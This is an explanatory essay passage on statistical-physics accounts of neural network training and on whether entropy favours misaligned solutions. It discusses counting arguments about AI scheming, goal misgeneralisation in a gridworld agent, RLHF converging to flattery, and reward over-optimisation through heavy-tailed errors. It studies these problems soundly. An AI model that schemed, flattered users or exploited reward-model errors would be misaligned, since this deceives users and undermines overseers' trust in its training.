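The width of a well measures how far the parameters can move before the training loss rises. It does not measure alignment, because the formula contains no information about behaviour on other inputs. Settings of the small two-weight network on the curve xy = 1 behave identically but differ in sharpness, so width also depends on more than behaviour. If the aligned well is narrow, free energy falls as copies leave it.

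### Global convergence for two-layer networks

For mean-field networks, free energy gives convergence to the best possible value. A mean-field network has one hidden layer and averages the contributions of its N neurons. When N is very large, the distribution ρ of the neurons' parameters determines the output. Here ρ describes the neurons within a single network, whereas the earlier distribution described many copies of a network. An equal mixture of two such distributions gives the average of the two networks' outputs, so its squared error is at most the average of their squared errors. The loss is therefore convex in ρ, though not in the weights, and has no poor local minima in the space of distributions.

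*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews the case where each neuron also receives uniform noise. The forces on each neuron depend on all the other neurons, so the landscape changes as the network learns. The free energy, here the network's loss minus T times the entropy of ρ, still falls, and its excess over the global minimum shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2αTt). This rate requires convexity, and the log-Sobolev inequality must hold with the same α for every landscape the neurons could create. With finitely many neurons, an error of order 1/N per neuron remains.

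The guaranteed convergence is often slow. The usual lower bounds on α become exponentially small as T falls, because single neurons may still have to cross barriers. The theorem also covers only networks with one hidden layer, and Huang and Deng emphasise that researchers add the noise by hand, so the theorem does not describe ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

In the two-feature problem, global convergence would even rule out alignment. Swapping the two features, accuracy and tone, leaves the training data, the entropy and any symmetric penalty unchanged. Since the minimum is unique, the network that attains it must treat both features alike, and training would approach that network from any starting point.

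### Noise that depends on position

The noise in stochastic gradient descent varies with position and direction. Suppose the two wells of the earlier example have the same depth and shape, but the noise variance is twice as large in the right-hand one. If h/T is 10 on the left, it is effectively 5 on the right, and copies leave the right-hand well far more often. In the steady state, the left-hand well holds about 99.5% of them, although the loss is equal in both. Training therefore no longer minimises the loss minus T times entropy.

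*Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles* (Chaudhari and Soatto, 2017) proves that a free energy always falls during training. This free energy is the average of a potential Φ, minus T times the entropy, where T is the step size divided by twice the batch size. The potential is Φ = −T ln r, where r is the steady distribution of the weights, and it equals the loss only if the noise is uniform.

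The proof uses the continuous-time approximation. It assumes that a unique steady distribution exists and that the circulating part of the motion neither concentrates nor spreads out copies. The decreasing quantity equals T·D(p‖r) up to a constant, so the theorem is close to the general result that relative entropy to the steady state falls for Markov processes. In principle, one can compute Φ from the gradient and the noise, and knowing Φ is equivalent to knowing the steady distribution.

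The noise in their networks was far from uniform. In small image classifiers, the matrix describing it had a rank of only 0.3% to 2% of its dimension, so batches pushed the parameters in very few of the available directions.

### Steady states that keep moving

Such noise can keep the parameters circulating after their distribution has stopped changing. An example is the bowl-shaped loss L = x²/2 + 3y²/2, with random kicks that always move x and y by equal amounts. After a kick, y returns three times as fast as x, so the parameters return along a different path. In the steady state, the average motion at each point follows closed ellipses, with one turn taking 2π/√3 ≈ 3.6 units of time. Physicists call this combination of a constant distribution and continuing circulation a non-equilibrium steady state. A certificate for such a system would have to show that the whole loop lies inside the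 aligned set.

To look for loops, Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network for 100,000 passes through reduced images of handwritten digits. After discarding the first 1,000 passes, they found slow periodic components in the weights and correlations over long delays. A pure random walk around a minimum would produce neither. These results are evidence of structured motion, but they don't establish that the motion follows the loops described by the theory.

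They also show a system that circles a saddle, but they drive its parameters with a hand-made force that is not the gradient of any loss. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) reach a more reassuring conclusion about saddles in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, which works directly with the discrete updates. They show that for every set of saddles there is a set of local minima that the updates visit exponentially more often in the long run. The favoured minimum depends on the noise as well as the loss, and it need not be the global minimum.

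Waiting times also change because, for squared error, the batch noise shrinks with the loss. Huang and Deng describe a result by Mori and colleagues in which the waiting time depends on the ratio of the losses at the top and bottom of a barrier instead of their difference. In a simplified calculation where the temperature is cL at loss L, the exponent h/T becomes the integral of dL/(cL), so the waiting time grows like (L_top/L_bottom)^(1/c). With c = 0.25, a climb from 0.01 to 0.1 gives a factor of 10,000, while a climb of the same height from 1.01 to 1.1 gives a factor of only 1.4. A run could therefore be much harder to dislodge once its loss is close to zero.

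Even the preference for wide wells depends on the noise. The noise is often strongest along the sharpest directions, which pushes training out of narrow wells. But *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves a model in which the global minima have many different sharpness values and training selects exactly one of them. This can look like a preference for flat or sharp solutions, depending on how unevenly the label noise is spread over the outputs.

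### Measuring an effective temperature

A more empirical approach is to measure loss and entropy first, then look for a temperature that fits. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that training with a fixed step size minimises U − TS, where U is the average loss, S is the entropy of the weights and T increases with the step size.

They trained small and large versions of an image classifier for 1.6 million updates at many step sizes, keeping the weights on a sphere of fixed size. They estimated the entropy S from the distances between nearby weight settings in windows of 1,000 snapshots. The effective temperature T is the slope dU/dS, where U is the steady loss. For example, if a slightly larger step size raises the loss by 0.02 and the entropy by 200, T is 0.0001.

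In the small network, which could not fit all the training images, the temperature rose smoothly with the step size. The large network behaved similarly at moderate step sizes, but at small ones its temperature fell towards zero and it kept approaching a minimum. Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute this to the gradient noise, which vanishes at the minimum if a model can fit every example perfectly, because each example's gradient is zero there. They expect large pretrained models to resemble the small network, because the training data exceed what the models can memorise, whereas models fine-tuned on a small dataset may resemble the large one.

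Sadrtdinov and colleagues choose the temperature T so that each steady state has a lower free energy than the steady states at other step sizes. Such a temperature exists whenever the curve of loss against entropy bends upwards. The data support that upward bend, but the experiment does not measure free energy falling during training, so the claim that training minimises it remains a hypothesis. The tests used only one batch size and no momentum, and the entropy estimate may be biased because there are so many dimensions.

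### Entropic forces and irreversibility

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derive a correction to the loss instead of fitting a temperature. To leading order in the step size η, training behaves like gradient flow on

L + (η/4)·(average squared size of the batch gradient),

plus any weight penalty. They call the added term an effective entropy, although it is not the Shannon entropy of a distribution. Its gradient is an entropic force that pushes the parameters towards settings where the updates are small and vary little between batches.

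The two-weight network shows the effect of this force. If its labels are noisy, so that the error e persists, each update is x ← x − ηey and y ← y − ηex. Every update therefore multiplies x² − y², which gradient flow keeps constant, by exactly 1 − η²e². With η = 0.1 and a mean squared error of 0.01, this difference shrinks by about 0.01% per update. From (2.06, 0.49) the network drifts along the curve xy = 1 towards (1, 1). In this case |x² − y²| decreases under the real updates, provided that each η²e² is below 1. But it measures only how unequal the two layers' weights are, and the network's output stays about the same.

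For larger networks, Ziyin and colleagues prove that, without a weight penalty, local minima of the corrected loss balance the gradients between layers. The corrected loss falls along its own gradient flow, but real training follows that flow only approximately. On L = sw²/2 with ηs = 0.1, one update multiplies w by 0.9, the corrected flow by 0.9003 and plain gradient flow by 0.905. The leading-order correction fails at the edge of stability, which full-batch training often reaches. There ηs = 2, and an update reverses w without shrinking it, while the corrected flow reduces it to about 2% of its size.

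*Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (Ziyin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proves that four measures of irreversibility all lead to the same correction, (η/4)|∇L|², to leading order. The first is the mismatch left when a step down the gradient is followed by an equal step up it. In the quadratic with ηs = 0.1, this pair of steps takes w to 0.99w. The other three are the error of the continuous-time approximation, a measure based on merging neighbouring steps, and a regularised form of physical entropy production. In the paper's experiments, the four measures agreed at small step sizes and differed at larger ones. The proof does not show that loss plus correction falls at every real update.

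They also warn against treating the step size as a temperature, since it scales the downhill motion as well as the noise. In one test they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to reverse sequences of 16 symbols, with 5% of the target symbols corrupted. After 1,000 updates they multiplied or divided the step size by five. The larger step size led to smaller fluctuations in the updates, whereas in a simple linear model it led to larger ones. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that the entropy of the weights rose with the step size. The two findings are compatible because weights can spread over a wider region while the updates within it become steadier.

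## Whether entropy favours misaligned solutions

Noisy training favours regions that contain many parameter settings, as the preference for wide wells shows. This seems to support what researchers call a counting argument for misalignment. On this argument, far more settings are misaligned than aligned, so random motion during training should carry a network into misalignment unless something prevents this.

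Joe Carlsmith, who studies risks from AI, gave a well-known counting argument about scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned during training so that it can pursue other goals later. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes it in two forms. In the strict form, a model that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so there are "more" schemers and, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one. In the hazy form, which Carlsmith finds more convincing, there are many ways for a model to become a schemer, so we should only give the possibility real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

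### What a count leaves out

Counting points in a continuous space requires a measure, a rule that assigns a weight to each part of the space. The online post *counting arguments in ai safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to show why this is a difficulty. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints uniformly on the circle, 1/2 if you pick its midpoint uniformly along a radius, and 1/4 if you pick its midpoint uniformly within the disc. The question therefore has no single answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord.

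The two-feature model has the same problem. Its zero-loss settings lie on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, where w₂ is the weight on tone. Suppose a model is acceptable if w₂ is at most 0.1. If w₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, 10% of the models are acceptable. The same models can be built by passing the tone signal through one weight v twice, so that w₂ = v². If v is uniform between 0 and 1, 32% are acceptable. Neither figure predicts the result of training. Gradient flow in the original parameters from any start near (0, 0) ends near (0.5, 0.5), so none of these runs gives an acceptable model.

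Even with an agreed measure, a count doesn't determine which way a system moves. Ishizaki (2026), in *On Drift Induced by Local Transition Asymmetry in Combinatorial State Spaces*, works out a case in which it does seem to. The task is to choose 40 items out of 200, and one of the roughly 2 × 10⁴² possible choices is the target. Each step swaps a random chosen item for a random unchosen one. If d is the number of wrong items, the expected change in d per step is

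1 − d/32.

A search that starts with one wrong item has 6,400 swaps available, of which 6,201 lead further from the target and one leads back to it. The search therefore drifts outwards until d is around 32, as the counting argument would predict. But Ishizaki points out that this drift comes from the number of wrong choices combined with small random moves, not from the number alone. If every step drew a new choice from the whole set, most draws would still be far from the target, but the search would have no tendency to move away from where it was.

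Guidance can overcome the drift. Suppose the search always accepts a swap that reduces d and accepts one that increases d only with probability exp(−β). By Ishizaki's formula, the balance point is 26 for β = 1 and 6 for β = 5. At β = 10 the search spends about 76% of its time exactly on the target, even though there are as many wrong choices as before. This guidance uses the distance to the target, so it assumes a measure of alignment that developers lack. The example still shows that we can't predict the outcome from the number of wrong choices without knowing how strong the guidance is and where it points.

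Training on data somehow steers networks strongly towards some solutions over others. Belrose and Pope show this with a parody of the counting argument, which concludes that almost all networks that fit their training data should fail on new data. They consider a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. With 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, there are about 10^430,100,828 different tables of answers. About 10^430,096,561 of these fit a training set of 992 problems, and nearly all of them are useless on any other problem. Yet trained networks do learn to add. Training can also reach bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit the training set and fail on new examples. They found parameter settings with near-perfect training accuracy but less than 53% accuracy on new examples, where guessing would give 50% and ordinary training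 gave 98.5%. These settings were often close to the ones that ordinary training found.

The parody shows that training need not find a bad solution even if most solutions are bad, but it is weaker as reassurance about alignment. The tests of addition and image recognition use new examples of the same kind as the training data, and the two-feature model would pass such a test perfectly while relying mostly on tone. Researchers also spent decades choosing architectures and training methods that generalise well, and they could see every failure in the test scores, but they have no test of that quality for scheming.

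A commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* argues that counts are evidence because friendly goals take up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any measure, unless someone builds specific information into the measure. The post's author agrees that counts are some evidence, but gives a counterexample from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Training also builds in a lot of specific information through the data and the objective. Whether that information leads to aligned behaviour depends on the training process, so a count that ignores the process provides little evidence about the outcome.

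### The "Second Law of Intelligence"

In the preprint *The Second Law of Intelligence*, Fadli (2025) argues that misaligned settings fill vastly more of parameter space than aligned ones, and proposes as a law that an optimiser therefore drifts towards them, as a gas spreads through a room. Fadli assumes a list of n possible goals, each with a probability pᵢ inferred from the model's behaviour, and defines the "ethical entropy" S as the Shannon entropy of these probabilities.

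Fadli's central theorem claims that S never falls under stochastic gradient descent without corrective feedback. The proposed equation is

dS/dt = σ − γ,

where σ is the entropy that noise and flaws in the objective produce, and γ is the rate of "alignment work", such as training on human feedback. To keep a model aligned, γ would have to exceed

γ_crit = (λ_max/2) ln N.

Here N is the number of parameters, and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its parameters. For 7 billion parameters and λ_max = 1.2, the threshold is 13.6.

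The entropy does not measure alignment, because it is zero whenever a model has a single goal, even a bad one. A split of 90% to 10% between two goals has the same entropy whichever goal gets the 90%. Fadli acknowledges that zero entropy means alignment only if the remaining goal is the intended one, but later describes an entropy of zero in a simulation as near-perfect alignment without checking which goal remained.

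The theorem is also false as stated. Suppose that, with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w)), a model pursues the goal its training rewards, and otherwise it pursues some other goal. The loss is again log(1 + exp(−w)), so gradient flow from w = 0 raises w forever. The entropy starts at ln 2, or 0.693, and drops to 0.057 by time 100 and 0.001 by time 10,000, without any alignment work. If the rewarded goal is the wrong one, the model becomes almost completely misaligned as its ethical entropy goes to zero.

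Fadli asserts that random fluctuations always add entropy on average. This fails at w = 0, where entropy is already at its maximum for two goals, so every random kick lowers it. A kick of size 1 in either direction reduces it to 0.582. The law would hold if a model's goal switched at random between alternatives at equal rates in both directions, because the steady state would then be uniform, and Shannon entropy rises towards a uniform steady state. Any objective that rewards one goal more than another makes these rates unequal.

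The threshold does not follow from the equation either. If dS/dt = σ − γ, the entropy stops rising once γ exceeds σ, so the threshold should be σ. σ ought to depend on the step size and the strength of the noise, and neither appears in (λ_max/2) ln N. The formula also depends on how the parameters are scaled. If an engineer stores every parameter at half its size and doubles it before use, the network computes the same outputs, but λ_max becomes four times as large and the threshold rises from 13.6 to about 54. Fadli bases the factor ln N on an approximate argument about the number of important directions in parameter space and concedes that it needs a more rigorous justification.

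The preprint's test on a "7B-parameter model" is a numerical integration of dS/dt = σ − γ, in which the 7 billion enters only as a value of N. No such model was trained. Without alignment work (γ = 0), the entropy S rises from 0.32 to 1.69 ± 1.08 over 10,000 steps. With γ = 20.4, it ends at 0.00 ± 0.00. Both results follow from the equation, because S must rise if γ is zero and must fall if γ is larger than σ.

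The reported statistics also contain errors. Fadli ran each condition 20 times and reports a t-statistic of −14.2 for the difference. The paper's graph shows standard deviations, and a standard deviation of 1.08 gives a standard error of 1.08/√20 ≈ 0.24 and a t-statistic with a magnitude of about 7. The difference would still be significant, but the test adds nothing because the equation already guarantees the result.

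Fadli also ran the equation with only one source of entropy at a time. From a starting value of 0.32, entropy rose by 0.80 to 1.12 with noise alone and by 0.57 to 0.89 with flaws in the objective alone. These increases add up to 1.37, exactly the increase in the combined run, as expected from an equation that assumes the two sources add. The results therefore don't support Fadli's reading of them as a sign that the sources reinforce each other when combined.

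### Measuring drift in real models

A follow-up preprint, *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025), uses real language models and sorts their replies into five categories: aligned help, misaligned help, appropriate refusal, inappropriate refusal and irrelevant replies. Annotators labelled 1,500 replies, and a small language model learned to sort them with 94.2% accuracy on replies held back for validation. The experiment used 100 prompts from two public test sets, one on truthfulness and one on harmful requests, and generated 100 replies to each prompt. Ethical entropy is the Shannon entropy of the distribution of replies across the five categories.

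Averaged over four model families, the entropy was 0.70 for "base" models and 0.12 for models tuned to follow instructions. The comparison is imperfect because true base models were not available for two of the families. For these, Fadli used older or less safety-tuned models, which had also had alignment training. Fadli notes that the results show only relative differences.

The lower entropy shows that the tuned models spread their replies over fewer categories, but those replies aren't necessarily better. A model that answers a delicate question well half the time and refuses it appropriately the other half has an entropy of 0.69, about the same as the base models, whereas a model that complies with every harmful request has an entropy of zero. The share of replies in the misaligned categories would measure alignment more directly, and the classifier already provides it.

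Fadli also reports that the entropy of base models rises by about 0.013 nats per interaction over 1,000 simulated interactions. (A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms.) At that rate the entropy would rise by 13 nats, but with five categories it can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61. A model starting from zero would reach that limit after 124 interactions. Entropy rose much more slowly in the paper's simulated chatbot study, from 0.32 to 0.68 over 500 interactions. That is 0.0007 per interaction, about an eighteenth of the first rate.

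According to the methods section, the simulation assumed a constant drift for the base models, so the steady rise does not confirm the law. Fadli also doesn't measure alignment work separately, but calculates it as the base model's drift minus the tuned model's. By this formula, a program that answered every message with the same insult would perform 0.013 nats of alignment work per interaction, because its entropy never changes. The experiment also compares finished models in use, without training them further, so it can't test a claim about what gradient descent does to a model's goals.

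Tracking behaviour over time is still a sound idea, and the classifier could help. Its entropy estimates correlated at 0.91 with those from human labels, and it confused aligned with misaligned help in fewer than 3% of cases. The proposed alarm would need a redesign, because it samples 50 replies and goes off if the entropy has changed by more than 0.001 since the previous prompt. If the replies split 45 to 5 between two categories, moving one reply to the smaller group changes the entropy by 0.04, so the alarm would go off almost constantly. A simpler monitor could track the share of misaligned replies to a fixed set of prompts. With 1,000 replies a week, a rise from 2% to 5% would be more than three standard errors.

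### Volume and loss together

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, contains a more careful version of the count. It describes Bayesian learning, in which the learner keeps a probability for every parameter setting instead of holding one setting and adjusting it. The learner begins with a prior distribution φ(w). After n examples, each setting w has a weight of

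exp(−nL_n(w))·φ(w),

where L_n(w) is its average loss on the examples. Apart from the prior, this is a Gibbs distribution with temperature 1/n. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of the total weight in it, so a lower free energy means a higher probability. For a small region around a minimum with loss L, Watanabe showed that, for large n,

free energy ≈ nL + λ log n.

The number λ, called the learning coefficient, describes how quickly the volume of parameter settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε decreases. That volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ. For one parameter with loss w², the condition w² ≤ ε gives an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. For w⁴ the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by only 10. A direction in which the loss does not change adds nothing to λ. The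 two-weight network with loss ½(xy − 1)² has a curve of minima, so its λ is 1/2 although it has two parameters.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the learning coefficient, λ, as the theory's version of simplicity. It is at most half the number of parameters, and often less in models such as neural networks, where many settings have the same effect. A network with billions of parameters can therefore be simple in this sense. Belrose and Pope object that arguments about "simpler" goals leave the word undefined, or define it so that it just means "more likely". The learning coefficient partly answers this, because it is defined without reference to how often training finds a solution, and researchers can estimate it for a trained network.

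Now compare an aligned solution with a misaligned one that has a higher loss but a lower learning coefficient. Write δ for the extra loss per example and Δ for the difference in λ. The misaligned solution has the lower free energy if nδ is less than Δ log n, that is, if

δ < Δ log(n)/n.

For Δ = 50, the misaligned solution is favoured at n = 10,000 if its extra loss is below 0.046. At a million examples, the limit drops to 0.0007. More data can therefore outweigh a preference for simplicity, and the change is abrupt. With an extra loss of δ = 0.01, the two free energies are equal at about 54,500 examples. At 50,000, the odds favour the misaligned solution by roughly 10¹⁸ to 1, and at 60,000 they favour the aligned one by more than 10²¹ to 1. These odds leave out smaller terms in the formula, including the effect of the prior. Such a jump is a phase transition in Watanabe's theory.

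If the losses are equal, δ is zero and the simpler solution is favoured at every n. More data of the same kind strengthens this preference, since the odds grow as n to the power Δ. The losses are equal when nothing in the training data distinguishes the intended goal from a simpler substitute.

The data usually distinguish the aligned and misaligned solutions a little. Suppose one example in a thousand does, and the misaligned solution has an extra loss of 0.5 on each of these. Then δ = 0.0005, and with Δ = 50 the aligned solution is favoured only after about 1.4 million examples. If the developer raises the share to one in a hundred, about 117,000 examples are enough. Adding examples that separate the two goals is therefore far more efficient than adding data in general, though somebody has to identify such examples, as in the two-feature model.

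On this account, entropy favours simple solutions, but the theory does not imply that misaligned solutions are simpler. If the intended behaviour has the lower learning coefficient and fits the data at least as well, the same formula favours alignment.

### A test in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning. Regret, the best achievable average reward minus the agent's own, replaces the loss, and n becomes the number of attempts the learner has seen. The paper's theorem gives the same formula, regret times n plus λ log n, but requires that no attempt can earn more than the best policy would earn on average from the same start. This condition holds in a game where every move has a fixed result, but it rules out tasks where a lucky attempt can beat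 that average.

For a policy that is only locally optimal, the theorem applies only under a further condition on how much the regret estimates vary, which has to be checked case by case. A simple policy that pursues the wrong goal and earns less reward as a result would be one such policy.

In the experiments' game, a mouse moves around an 11 by 11 grid and gets a reward for reaching the cheese, which is larger the sooner it arrives. In the main runs, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of games and anywhere at random in the rest. A network with 15 convolutional layers controls the mouse. The game has only 14,520 possible positions, so Elliott and colleagues can calculate the regret exactly.

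Training typically passed through three long phases with rapid changes between them. The agent first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Over 25 training runs, the average learning coefficients were:

| Behaviour | Learning coefficient | Standard deviation |
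|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| To the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 | 47 |
| Straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each transition, the regret dropped sharply while the learning coefficient rose, as the theory predicts. Late in the final phase, the coefficient slowly declined although the behaviour stayed about the same, which suggests that training was finding simpler ways to produce that behaviour.

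The second phase is a small example of misalignment. Elliott and colleagues note that if they had stopped their illustrated run at checkpoint 2,000, the agent would have sought the corner instead of the cheese, as its designer wanted. Further training corrected this because the corner strategy failed in many games. If every training game puts the cheese in the corner, seeking either one earns the same reward, and the agent keeps going to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

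The timing of the transitions also fits the theory. The reward is multiplied by γ for every step the mouse takes, so ten wasted steps reduce it by about 26% at γ = 0.97 but only about 10% at γ = 0.99. A higher γ therefore lowers the regret of a wasteful strategy, and the theory predicts that the agent will keep such a strategy for longer. In the experiments, agents with a higher γ did take longer to switch from random up-and-left moves to the corner strategy, and some skipped the corner strategy altogether.

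One remedy is to choose training games that expose the difference between the goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that minimises regret in the worst environment instead of maximising the average reward. It shows theoretically that goal misgeneralisation can persist under approximate training on average reward but not on worst-case regret. In gridworld experiments, existing methods based on this idea were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the ideal policy. In the inequality above, concentrating training on the worst environments increases δ.

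### From Bayesian learning to gradient training

These experiments used ordinary gradient updates, while the theorem describes a Bayesian learner. *Math for AI safety* likewise notes that the original theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent. A Bayesian learner compares all regions of parameter space at once, so it moves to another region as soon as the free energy there is lower. A network in training moves in small steps, so a high barrier may keep it in a region that a Bayesian learner would have left long before. Elliott and colleagues call the relation between the two kinds of learning an open problem and treat the theory as a source of predictions to test.

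The agreement so far is suggestive, but almost any measure of complexity would rise as the agent improved, because a policy that takes account of where the cheese is has to respond to more information than one that ignores it. The coefficient would therefore rise if a trade-off between regret and complexity governed training, but also if the agent learned easy things first for some other reason. The effect of γ is somewhat better evidence because it concerns when the transitions happen, although a stronger reward signal would also speed up learning without that trade-off.

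Elliott and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that their results bear on larger systems. For example, for an agent trained on many different tasks, acquiring resources everywhere might be simpler than learning a separate strategy for each task, and the agent might then do so even if it earned somewhat less reward. To apply the inequality to a language model, a developer would need the learning coefficients of both the aligned and the misaligned solution. The usual method estimates the coefficient by adding noise to a trained network's updates, keeping the network close to its current parameters and measuring how much its loss increases. The developer would therefore need an example of each solution, and a developer who already had a network known to be aligned would have less need for the comparison.

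## Relative entropy in training from human feedback

Entropy enters training from human feedback directly, because developers write a relative entropy into the objective. They start from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage, and train a copy to score well with the reward model without moving far from the reference. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives reply y, π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model, and r(y) the reward model's score. Training tries to maximise

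J(π) = average of r(y) under π − β·D(π‖π_ref),

where β sets the price of moving away. The reward model has learned from a limited set of human judgements, so its scores are likely to be least reliable on unusual replies. The penalty is meant to keep the model among replies where the scores are roughly right.

### The optimum and a Lyapunov function for it

The best distribution is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

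where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and put the result into J, which gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β·D(π‖π\*).

Z does not depend on π, so J is largest when the relative entropy is zero, that is, when π = π\*. π\* is again the Gibbs distribution, with −r as the loss, β as the temperature and the reference model as the starting weights.

Policy gradient methods raise the probability of replies that do better than average. The natural policy gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the distribution, not the parameters. Its idealised continuous version is

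d ln π(y)/dt = a(y) − average of a under π, with a(y) = r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

This is the replicator equation from the first section, with a(y) as the fitness of reply y. The formula for π\* turns a(y) into β ln(π\*(y)/π(y)) plus a constant, and the average of ln(π\*/π) under π is −D(π‖π\*). Therefore

d ln π(y)/dt = β[ln(π\*(y)/π(y)) + D(π‖π\*)].

Now take V = D(π\*‖π), which is the sum of π\*(y)·ln(π\*(y)/π(y)) over all replies. Only ln π(y) changes with time, so

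dV/dt = −β[D(π\*‖π) + D(π‖π\*)].

Both terms in the bracket are positive except at π\*, so V falls at least as fast as exp(−βt). This is a Lyapunov proof for an objective that developers use to align models, and it holds for every starting policy that gives each reply a positive probability.

Carrillo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flow*, study the same flow for general probability distributions, with β = 1. They prove the corresponding inequality and stress that the rate does not depend on the target. Unlike Langevin dynamics, this flow has no barriers to cross, because probability can pass directly from one reply to any other. The path also has a formula. At time t, the gap between the log-odds of any two replies and their final value is exactly exp(−βt) times its initial size.

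### What the proof assumes

The derivation requires exact gradients, infinitely small steps, a separate adjustable probability for every reply, and a fixed reward model. (Developers often retrain the reward model on the new model's outputs, which moves π\* during the run.)

Finite steps by themselves do little harm to convergence. *Anchor-Changing Regularized Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses an earlier theorem that natural-gradient updates of limited size still converge exponentially when the gradients are exact. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) proves that the continuous flow in multi-step decision problems converges exponentially at any rate below the strength of the regularisation.

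The ordinary policy gradient can be much slower than the natural gradient. With two replies and one adjustable score for each, the log-odds move at 2π(1 − π) times their speed under the natural gradient, where π is the probability of one of the replies. If π is 0.001, they move about 500 times more slowly.

Training also cannot adjust the probability of each reply independently, since changing a language model's parameters to favour one reply affects many others. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) proves fast convergence for log-linear models, in which the unnormalised log-probability of a reply is a linear function of the parameters. The proof keeps the reward and the dataset fixed.

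Hernandez, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data*, quantify what remains of the proof when several idealisations fail at once. They study the control of continuously moving systems such as wheeled robots, with an entropy bonus of strength λ. Their Lyapunov function is the shortfall in the objective plus a multiple of the relative entropy between the optimal and the current policy. For single replies, the analogous function would be β[D(π\*‖π) + D(π‖π\*)]. After n updates of size h it is at most

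(1 − λh)ⁿ × (its starting value) + 2ε₁/ρ + ε₂/(λρ) + Ch/λ,

where ρ is the rate at which future rewards are discounted, ε₁ and ε₂ bound the errors in estimating and representing the update, and C is a constant. The policy therefore reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum. Two of the three leftover terms have λ in the denominator, so a penalty five times weaker makes them five times larger. The theorem also assumes that the same error bounds hold at every update, which a developer would have to establish for the run in question.

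### Convergence to flattery

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The reference model gives an honest answer half the time and a flattering one half the time. The reward model scores the honest answer 1.0 and the flattering one 1.5, perhaps because the people who judged its training examples liked compliments. With β = 0.25, training converges to odds of exp(0.5/0.25) = e², or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of flattery, so the trained model gives the flattering answer about 88% of the time.

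| Time | Flattering answers | V = D(π\*‖π) | Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.328 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 78% | 0.034 | 0.527 |
| 8 | 85% | 0.004 | 0.424 |
| Limit | 88% | 0 | 0.365 |

The Lyapunov function V decreases throughout training, while the share of honest answers drops from 50% to 12%. The proof shows that the system converges to agreement with the reward model, including all of the reward model's errors.

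A stronger penalty reduces the damage. With β = 1 the limit is 62% flattery, and with β = 0.1 it is 99.3%. But the penalty limits good changes as much as bad ones. If the honest answer had the higher score, β = 1 would leave 38% flattery and β = 0.1 would leave 0.7%.

A guarantee about the reward model would turn the convergence proof into a guarantee about behaviour. If every score is within δ of the correct one, the probability of any set of replies under π\* differs from its probability under the correct optimum by a factor of at most exp(2δ/β). With δ = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the factor is about 1.5, so if the correct optimum gave harmful replies 1% of the time, π\* would do so at most 1.5% of the time. With δ = 0.5, the factor is about 55 and the guarantee is nearly useless. The error bound δ must also hold for every reply the model could give, including kinds that no human has judged.

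### When the score rises and quality falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of such errors in 2023. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. As the relative entropy to the reference grew, the scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, while the score from the large one rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. When it happens, a run that stops early can produce a better model than one that converges, even though V would still be falling at the stopping point.

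Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether the penalty can prevent it. They write the score as a reply's true value plus an error, and find that whether the penalty works depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than exp(−ct) for every c > 0.

For example, suppose that under the reference model an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion replies. If the trained model makes them once in a hundred replies and otherwise behaves as before, its average error rises by 15, at a relative entropy of 0.15. If it instead makes errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 replies, the average again rises by 15, but the relative entropy is only 0.0024. By concentrating on rarer and larger errors, the model can raise its average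 score by any amount while the relative entropy stays close to zero. Its other replies are the same as before, so it is no more useful than the reference model.

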